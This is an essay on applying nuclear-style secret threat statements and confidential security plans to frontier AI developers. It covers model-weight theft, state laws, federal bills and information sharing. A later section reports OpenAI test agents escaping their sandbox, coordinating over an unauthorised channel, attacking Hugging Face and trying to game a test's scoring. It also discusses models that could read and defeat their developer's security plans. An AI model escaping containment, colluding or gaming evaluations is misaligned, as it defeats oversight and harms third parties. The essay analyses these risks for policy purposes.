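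In the policy, Anthropic makes two conditional promises. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety along the lines of its recommendations. If all its competitors had strong protections, it would match those protections. Anthropic would judge whether each condition applied.

The recommended level of security also depends on who has agreed to the rules. Developers would defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are outside a credible system of governance, but participants in that system wouldn't have to be treated as threats to one another's weights. A DBT can change when the threat changes, but here a political agreement could remove a state from the list of attackers.

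### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety goals, but it leaves some information out of the public versions of both. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that one reason is to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". The full roadmap is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The public version still shows some of the company's priorities. As of May 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) aimed to reach goals in its security research projects that September, because it expected that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it.

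Anthropic's reasons for redacting risk reports include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to "disclose the existence of each redaction" and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

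An outside reviewer must also examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk themselves. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publishes an opinion on both the redactions and the risks. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice.

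This resembles the list of documents that the NRC had to produce in the Diablo Canyon case, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. But the NRC can restrict information as SGI only for security reasons, while Anthropic may also redact to protect its business. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applies to a given redaction.

### Other developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

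The criteria covered risk management as a whole, including measures to prevent model theft. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite. The scores reflect what companies promise in public rather than how secure they are, so a company with excellent security but a short public document would score badly.

Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their promises. Many policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. The NRC's terms "adequate" and "reasonable assurance" are also vague, but NRC inspectors can compare a site with a confidential plan that is more precise. An AI developer that has a more precise plan usually doesn't have to show it to an inspector.

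### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. All three let developers withhold details and send some information only to officials.

| Rule | What developers publish | What they may withhold | What they report only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, including how they secure unreleased model weights | Details whose release would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
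| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | Similar details | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risks | Details that would weaken their protections, and sensitive commercial information | The framework and model reports, and serious incidents |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its framework requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that redacts its framework must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports filed under SB 53, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

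SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state could copy a model's weights and study them without triggering a report under that part of the law.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a developer could violate a commitment to stop state attackers but probably couldn't violate a general description of its security.

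New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It is broadly similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read more than the public can. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

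### Voluntary commitments to the White House

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, limit access to employees whose jobs require it, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. They did not promise to reach a specific level of security or to stop a particular attacker.

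### Which nuclear documents have an AI counterpart

| Nuclear document | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on physical protection | None | No treaty requires states to protect AI models from theft or sabotage |
| IAEA recommendations | RAND's levels and the SL5 draft | Governments haven't approved them |
| National laws and regulations | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act | They don't set a specific level of security |
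| Public guidance on compliance | The EU Code of Practice | Developers choose which state attackers to include |
| Restricted guidance | None publicly known | Developers rely on public guidance and their own experts |
| DBT specifics | None publicly known | Each developer chooses its own attackers |
| Site security plan | A developer's internal security plan | No regulator has to approve it |
| SGI rules | Trade secret law, contracts and company redactions | They protect a company's interests more than the public's |

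AI has counterparts to most of the public documents in the nuclear system. It mainly lacks the restricted documents that governments write and the official approval of each operator's plan.

No government is publicly known to have issued AI developers a binding threat statement. The EU Code comes closest, because it names broad types of attacker that a developer's security goal must cover. But it is voluntary, and it leaves the developer to judge how capable those attackers are.

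A secret threat statement could exist, but a government would have trouble imposing one on the whole industry in secret. The NRC disclosed that its 2003 orders existed, and it could issue them because operators already needed its licence. The United States has no equivalent licence for developing a frontier model, so a public law would first have to give someone the power to require every developer to defeat a particular attacker. A government could put confidential security terms into a contract for classified work, but those would bind only the company that signed it.

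## What would a nuclear-style split look like for frontier AI?

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, described what an American law might contain if it gave a regulator power over AI developers' security. The RAND researchers studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. They also interviewed experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry, and arrived at four options.

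| Option | Who takes part | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Companies that want help | Low | Low |

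The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. Only the first option would, like nuclear regulation, bind developers that don't want to take part. Mitch and colleagues call this option SAFE-AI, but it is separate from the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that members of Congress released in December 2026.

The first option includes a public duty, confidential security plans, government tests and an annual public report, but no secret statement of the threats that developers must defeat. Mitch and colleagues discuss intelligence sharing separately, as help that the government could offer. A nuclear-style split would link the public duty to that intelligence, so that what each developer had to do would depend on the intelligence.

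### The five documents

The whole arrangement would need five documents. In the last column, "proposed" means Mitch and colleagues suggested the idea, and "inferred" means it follows from nuclear practice.

| Document | Possible author | Readers | Updates | Proposed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public duty and attacker categories | Congress and a regulator | Anyone | Every two years | Duty proposed; numbered categories and timing inferred |
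| Restricted threat statement | Intelligence agencies and the regulator | The regulator and a few approved people at each developer | Every six months, with alerts in between | Inferred |
| Security plan | The developer | Its security staff and the regulator | Every year, and before major changes | Plan proposed; timing inferred |
| Test report | Government testers | The developer and the regulator | Every year for the most capable models | Periodic tests proposed; yearly timing inferred |
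| Public summary | The regulator | Anyone | Every year | Proposed |

A requirement to protect model weights from an OC4 attacker illustrates how the documents would fit together. OC4 is RAND's category for a state-backed operation with about 100 specialists and a budget of up to $10 million.

### The public duty

General duties to protect model weights already exist. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state and international rules and finds that nearly all require such security measures. The law that Mitch and colleagues describe would be more specific about the attacker. One example they give is a duty to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights.

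This rule is performance-based, and the regulator would add prescriptive rules roughly equivalent to RAND's Security Level 3. The regulator would be a stronger version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that now tests models by agreement with developers.

The strictest duties would apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could change this threshold, and would probably have to do so often because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

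The word "sophisticated" is as vague as "adequate" in the nuclear rules. Naming OC4 in the public rule would let outsiders know roughly how strong an attacker the rule covers, without revealing how any company defends itself.

It would also limit what developers must defend against. Mitch and colleagues aim for roughly Security Levels 3 and 4, so even the strictest tier wouldn't require a developer to stop an OC5 operation, the kind that a leading state makes a top priority. The law could state that developers must defeat OC4 attackers on their own and that the government shares responsibility for anything stronger. A DBT sets a similar limit for nuclear operators.

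Penalties would depend on how serious the violation was. For the worst failures, Mitch and colleagues suggest a fine that starts at $10 million and grows by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. After that, the regulator would have to rely on its other powers, such as stopping the company from training or deploying models.

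### The restricted threat statement

A developer can learn from the OC4 category how large an operation to expect, but its security team also needs to know how such attackers behave. A restricted statement could cover which states are targeting AI developers, whether they tend to work through networks, employees or suppliers, and how much AI agents add to what 100 specialists can do. It would describe only the attackers, not any developer's weaknesses.

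*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the federal hub for information about AI risks. CAISI would contribute what it learns from developers and outside evaluators. The memo doesn't propose a binding threat statement, but the same two bodies could write one, with ODNI assessing the threat and CAISI, as the regulator, deciding how much of it developers must defeat.

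Keeping those jobs apart would avoid a problem that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where the analysts assessing the threat also collected the industry's complaints about cost. AI developers should be able to tell the regulator, but not ODNI, what a tougher threat statement would cost them.

The regulator could treat the threat statement as guidance, as the NRC does with its adversary characteristics documents, and enforce it by refusing to approve security plans that don't address it. It could then update the statement without writing a new public rule.

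Congress would also need to protect the statement by law, perhaps with a category like Safeguards Information (SGI). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. But they warn that classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning the government would block speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. A category that covered only threat statements and security plans should be easier to defend in court, because researchers could still publish their methods.

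### Getting the information to developers

Sharing intelligence with companies often works badly. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that some government information was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that they had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert said the government shares too much technical data that companies can get for themselves, such as signs of a particular intrusion, and wanted more of the broad assessments that help executives decide how much to spend on security.

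A threat statement would be mostly this second kind of information. A statement describing an OC4 attacker could help a chief executive decide whether to isolate the systems that hold the weights, a step that may take a year and slow research. A list of suspicious network addresses wouldn't help with that decision.

The government could deliver the information in two ways. It could grant security clearances to some of a developer's employees, who would see more detail but would have to read it in a secure room and couldn't share it with most of their colleagues. Or it could write tearlines, which are shortened reports that omit anything that would reveal a source. The whole security team could use a tearline, but they might have to take its conclusions on trust. A developer would probably need both, with a few cleared people reading the full statement and everyone else working from tearlines.

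Mitch and colleagues give an example of how alerts could work between updates. Intelligence agencies notice a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI developers and write a tearline about it. A lead agency sends it to the developers, whose security teams search their own systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agencies. They then send more details to the affected developers. Each company learns about attacks on its competitors, and no company has to admit publicly that it was attacked.

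Mitch and colleagues would make one agency the main contact for all developers. Rosen and Covino would have ODNI build channels to industry at several levels of classification, the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its existing industry partnership to AI developers and data centres, and CAISI negotiate agreements to test models. Each agency's role is sensible, but a developer might end up dealing with all three, which is close to what the interviewees complained about.

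### The developer's security plan

Developers in the top two tiers would assess weaknesses in their computer systems, buildings, staffing and supply chains, then write a plan for meeting the standards. The regulator would review and approve the plan, and inspectors would check whether the company follows it.

For the OC4 requirement, the plan could show where copies of the weights are stored, who can access them, how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, and how staff would detect and stop a theft. It should also explain which part of the threat statement each measure answers. A reader could work out much of the threat from the plan, so the plan would need the same legal protection as the statement.

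Reviewers would have few benchmarks at first. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's earlier report on model weights with five existing sets of security standards. They found no detailed standard for several measures, including monitoring how people and programs use the weights, and they want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to fill these gaps.

AI developers also change their operations much faster than nuclear plants do, and can move their model weights to another company's data centre within weeks. The regulator could require approval for such a move but let developers make smaller changes without it, much as the NRC lets operators revise detailed procedures. Developers that rent computers would need contracts requiring the owner to follow the relevant part of the plan.

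### Independent testing

The closest equivalent of a force-on-force exercise is a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a computer network. Mitch and colleagues propose that experts from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carry out these tests on the highest-risk developers. Some government testers can use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign states, which private testers usually can't.

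Government testers can also take longer than commercial ones. CISA's testers once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. An OC4 operation may last a year, so a short test could fail to cover an attacker who gets in and waits.

To test the OC4 requirement, testers would read the threat statement, imitate the attackers it describes, and try to steal a dummy file stored the same way as the weights. Their report would cover how far they got, when the developer noticed, and what the developer should fix. Only the developer and the regulator would see the details.

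One practical obstacle is that government test teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in 2025. Another is that developers may worry about exposing their intellectual property or attracting more scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the testers explain each step to the company's security staff as they go. These exercises could build trust and teach the staff a lot, but they can't show whether the staff would notice a real intruder. Nuclear exercises had the same flaw when guards knew about them in advance.

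It's also unclear who should do the testing if the government can't. Rosen and Covino want a federal system for accrediting private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a private system would have to start from scratch, and that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. The nuclear experience also favours government testers, at least for choosing the targets and judging the results.

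### The public summary

Mitch and colleagues would have the regulator publish an annual report on common problems and trends without naming the developers. For the OC4 requirement, the report could say how many developers have approved plans, how often testers reached the dummy weights, and how long the defenders took to notice.

A report on only about five developers might let readers guess which one had failed. The NRC's yearly report covers more sites, so each one is easier to keep anonymous. An AI regulator could combine two or three years of results, or hold back a figure until the developer had fixed the problem.

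The researchers would also let the regulator publicly name developers that don't comply, and describe the violation and how the company responded. They suggest giving developers 30 days to correct a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. But a developer that misses the deadline still has the weakness, and describing it could help attackers. The regulator could publish the company's name, the rule it broke and the size of the fine, and keep the technical details secret until the company fixes the weakness.

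### The bills in Congress

The federal government already makes secret decisions about frontier AI, although they concern model releases more than the theft of weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment. It also describes a project calling for independent assessment and published criteria. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". By contrast, nuclear operators can at least read a public outline of what the government expects.

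Congress is considering three bills that would create a more formal system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set standards; most measures start after 18 months |
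| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to the nuclear model, because government employees would test models against the government's own standards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Only one of the sponsors is a Republican.

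The MONITOR Act comes closest to a nuclear licence, but it would require approval only before release. That is too late to protect the weights, which a thief could steal as soon as training finished, or even earlier. The SAFE AI Act would act sooner, by having evaluators test models before developers use them internally. A security duty would have to begin when training does, and Mitch and colleagues would have developers register their training runs with the regulator.

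The FRONTIER Act could help with reporting. The version introduced in July 2026 counted unauthorised access to model weights as a "critical safety incident", according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. California's law counts a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The July version also called for a yearly GAO report on whether auditors were independent. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

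Outside Congress, the groups calling for stricter rules mostly want more openness. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), organisations including Public Citizen, which had earlier challenged the nuclear DBT in court, and Consumer Reports asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* accepts that some evidence has to be secret. It proposes that evaluators consult agencies with relevant classified information, but be as transparent as practicable so that the public can understand their decisions.

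### An international version

A similar split could work between countries. States would agree on public guidance, including a common scale of attackers and suitable measures for each level, but each state would write its own threat statement. The IAEA's guidance on physical protection works this way. The British and American governments could then both require developers to stop an OC4 attacker while disagreeing about which foreign services posed the greatest threat. Close allies could share more, and Rosen and Covino already recommend more information sharing and joint testing between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

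Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA usually go further. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most capable systems, with the power to inspect them, require audits and restrict their use. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported a similar agency the following month. In 2024, a UN advisory body considered the idea and didn't recommend creating an agency yet, but it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

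These proposals borrow mainly from the IAEA's inspections, which check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA only gives advice on guards and fences. An international body for AI security could also start by giving advice, which would be easier for governments to accept because they wouldn't have to reveal their intelligence or their developers' defences.

Even so, governments would find it harder to agree about AI than about nuclear sites. Most states want to stop terrorists from stealing uranium. The most capable thieves of model weights are intelligence services, and their governments would be helping to write the guidance. Those governments might agree on how to stop criminals and terrorists, but a government is unlikely to help others defend against its own spies. Common guidance would therefore probably be most useful against attackers up to OC3, and allies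 would have to work out defenses against stronger attackers among themselves.

### Where the nuclear model fits badly

Weights are much easier to copy than uranium is to steal. A theft of uranium leaves less material at the site, and police may be able to recover it. A developer whose weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and it can never be sure it has recovered every copy. Annual tests and incident reports would therefore help less after a theft than they do at a nuclear site, and the plan would have to focus more on prevention. Developers can still make theft harder, because the files are very large and the systems that hold them can be set to limit how fast data leaves. A stolen model also loses some of its commercial value as newer ones appear, although one that could help someone make a weapon would remain dangerous.

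The threat also changes faster. The IAEA suggests reviewing a DBT every 12 to 18 months. According to Rosen and Covino, the estimated performance of AI models is doubling every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year and about 23-fold in 18 months. An attacker's strength may not grow at the same rate, but a threat statement written 18 months ago could badly underestimate what a small team can do with AI agents, so a six-month cycle seems more suitable. Rosen and Covino also want the government to decide in advance which warning signs to watch for and how to respond to each. A regulator could apply this to the threat statement, so that a sudden improvement in AI models' hacking ability would trigger an early review.

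More frequent updates would be hard to follow for slow projects, because a developer can't rebuild a data centre every six months. The statement could estimate the threat two or three years ahead for projects such as buildings and specialised chips, and the alerts could cover measures that staff can change quickly.

Developers may also know more than the government about the technology and about attacks on their own networks. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that officials may lack the expertise to write good requirements and keep them up to date. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring government assessments would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. Rosen and Covino recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and creating a reserve of outside experts with security clearances whom the government could call on in a crisis. This would help,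 but many of those experts would probably have worked for AI developers or hope to do so, so the regulator would need conflict-of-interest rules, especially for anyone who helped define the threat.

Developers also employ many researchers from other countries, but normally only American citizens can get a full security clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest a background investigation without a clearance, which could cover foreign employees but would need new legal powers. The government could also check names against its databases and tell the company only whether each person had passed. Such checks at chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But databases contain mistakes, vetting can drive away good researchers, and the agency that handles clearances already has a backlog.

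Most employees wouldn't need to see the threat statement. A few cleared people could turn it into specific instructions, such as who may enter a room or approve a data transfer, and their colleagues could follow those instructions without knowing the intelligence behind them. Prescriptive nuclear rules work the same way. But an engineer who doesn't know the reason for a measure may weaken it by accident or fail to notice that it no longer works.

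The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI model, unlike uranium, may itself be an adversary. Jacobs said in her press release that developers' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". RAND classifies human attackers by their numbers and budgets, which makes little sense for a model that already runs on the developer's computers and can copy itself. The threat statement would need a separate category for the model, based on tests of what it can do.

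Much of that evidence would have to come from models the public can't use. Rosen and Covino note that the government's existing testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, and they want CAISI to negotiate access to internal ones too. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI require developers to maintain a specified level of human oversight.

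The developer would also have to keep the secret threat statement, security plan and test reports on computers that its own models can't reach. A developer that uses AI agents for most of its programming may give them access to its files, and an agent that read the security plan would have the details of how the company intended to stop it. American rules already require isolated computers for SGI, so this part of the nuclear system would carry over well. But the SL5 draft so far has no measures specific to a hostile model, so a regulator reviewing the plan would have little agreed guidance on what counts as an adequate defence.

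## What would the split cost AI security in scrutiny and shared learning?

Under a nuclear-style split, most people would learn about AI developers' security mainly from a regulator's yearly summary. Experience with other security rules suggests they would struggle to tell from that summary whether the system was working.

### Judging security without performance data

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes but couldn't draw firm conclusions about which produced the best security, because there was too little public data on how well the regulated companies performed.

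They did find faults that auditors and other outsiders had made public. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Some scanning tools used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The government hadn't updated its computer security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. These findings show that enforcement was weak, but not how often attackers succeeded. If an AI regime kept its audits confidential too, outsiders might learn even less.

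Counting thefts wouldn't help much either, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose each of five developers independently had a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of a year with no thefts would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the chance of three such years in a row would be about 21 percent. A regulator could truthfully report no thefts for years while security was poor. Some thefts might also go unnoticed.

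Test results would be more informative, since testers can attack every developer every year. But to show that its rules had improved security, a regulator would have to test developers before the rules took effect and keep later tests similar enough for readers to compare the results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. The agents weren't stealing model weights, so a regime that covered only weight theft might have ignored the incident. The companies published an unusual amount about it, which makes it possible to ask what a confidential regime would have withheld.

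Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI knew who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19. On July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on July 21. OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened".

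More detail followed in a technical post-mortem from Hugging Face on July 29 and a 37-page report from OpenAI on August 26. In a public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this activity was.

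OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised channel to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

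The investigators also corrected a common explanation of the attack. Early coverage, such as an article by The Decoder, reported that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. A developer that relied on the first explanation might have focused on hiding the answers, which wouldn't have removed the main motive.

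### What a confidential regime would have withheld

The table compares what the companies and investigators published with what rules like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) would probably have allowed. The third column is an inference from nuclear practice.

| Published fact | Who published it | Probable treatment under nuclear-style rules | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Public, unless the rules also bound victims | Hugging Face's customers, including OpenAI |
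| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI | Possibly anonymous, in a yearly total | Legislators, researchers and other developers |
| OpenAI took about a week to find out | OpenAI | Secret, at least until OpenAI improved its monitoring | Anyone judging OpenAI's oversight of its models |
| Why the agents attacked | METR | Secret, as part of a test or inspection report | Developers designing similar tests |
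| Technical evidence of the intrusion | Hugging Face | Secret | Security teams with similar systems, and attackers |

People outside the two companies soon used some of these facts. According to The Decoder, METR cited the incident when it called on AI companies to log such behaviour systematically and have independent researchers examine the worst cases. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs mentioned models that hack other companies when she released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Without a public incident, she could still have made a general argument about dangerous models, but that argument would have been easier to dismiss.

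Outsiders also benefited from seeing the story change. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an account on a personal website, lists several corrections, including OpenAI's later clarification that incidents involving two other organisations were separate. In a confidential regime, the first version might have reached only a few officials, and nobody else could have noticed a mistake in it.

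Even so, OpenAI decided what to include. Forlini found that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the wording contributed to the agents' behaviour. A regulator with the power to demand documents might have made OpenAI hand them over. Under a confidential regime, officials could therefore have learned more than OpenAI published, but the public could have learned much less than it did.

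### How developers share information now

Developers have several ways to learn about threats without waiting for a public report. One is through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can get warnings to the people who most need them, but outsiders can't easily tell how often the companies share information or what they leave out.

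Government agencies also send companies alerts about attacks and maintain public records of software flaws, but both services have shrunk. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was issuing fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now adds context to only some of the flaws in its public database. Daniel blamed cuts to staff and funding.

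The main American law on sharing cyber threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. The antitrust protection matters for frontier developers because the companies sharing information would be a few direct competitors.

The Act's long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice and will expire again on December 11, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law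 through defense authorization* (2026). Both parties broadly support a long extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked it. He wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He wants Congress to update the Act's definitions for AI. He thinks the current definitions could already cover much of what developers need to share, but he would add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A developer whose own agents have escaped a test might also be unsure whether its report of the escape counts as information about a cyber threat.

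None of these channels guarantees that anyone will investigate the cause of an incident, as nuclear operators routinely do after a safety failure. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a system modelled partly on the nuclear industry's. A developer would write a structured argument that its model doesn't threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. Officials could then investigate, demand information and order changes.

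This definition could have produced an earlier warning in the OpenAI case. If the company had claimed that its test environment kept agents isolated, its team's observations in late May would have undermined that claim about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But Apollo Research proposed these arguments for deployed models, and the main model in the attack was for internal use only. Someone at OpenAI would also have had to recognise that the activity mattered.

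### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Sharing information helps only if someone acts on it, and even then the repair may not go far enough. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. According to OpenAI, its security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the system in early July. By July 8, the agents had found new ways around the controls.

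The repairs addressed the flaws the security team knew about, but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. One of the company's teams had seen signs of that tendency in late May. If the people making the repairs had known this, they might have responded more broadly.

An AI security regulator could also create more repair work than developers can handle. If its testers used AI to search every developer's systems, they might report thousands of findings a year, and a developer's security team could spend its time sorting them instead of fixing the most dangerous ones. The regulator would need to rank the findings so that repair deadlines applied to the most dangerous ones first.

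### Workshops without classified information

Experts from different fields can sometimes work on a security problem without sharing their secrets. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together to discuss how criminals or terrorists might misuse AI against nuclear sites. The project included virtual meetings in July and October, as well as private consultations.

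The organisers avoided classified information by leaving out nuclear weapon design and concentrating on theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. Since obtaining the material is the main obstacle for a terrorist group, participants could discuss site protection in general terms. They considered whether AI would help an attacker choose a target, plan an attack or carry one out, but did not examine any particular site's defences.

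Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that participants expected AI to help attackers mainly with choosing targets and planning, because it can combine large amounts of public information. They concluded that most of the responsibility for dealing with this would fall on the nuclear industry, partly because attackers can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

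But the participants couldn't settle how much difference AI makes. Some pointed out that older software can also search large document collections. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that developers without realistic details of threats and weaknesses struggle to design good tests or decide what result should count as dangerous. For example, a developer's model might write a convincing plan for getting past a fence, but only someone who knew the site could tell whether the plan would work.

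A confidential AI regime would leave outside researchers in a similar position. They could identify types of threat and suggest general protections, but they couldn't check whether a developer's defences would stop a capable attacker. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings where participants could share some sensitive information and nobody could attribute remarks to individuals. This would encourage participants to speak frankly, but people who didn't attend would find it harder to judge the evidence.

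### The case for secrecy

A foreign intelligence service can use AI to read everything a developer publishes. This weakens the usual assumption that a detail is safe to release if it reveals little by itself. Case Lackner and Kara note that the public documents on nuclear sites were once too numerous and technical for most attackers to use, but a frontier model could search them for weaknesses and perhaps fill in what officials had redacted. Someone could also combine an AI developer's safety framework, incident reports and job advertisements to work out which defences it lacked.

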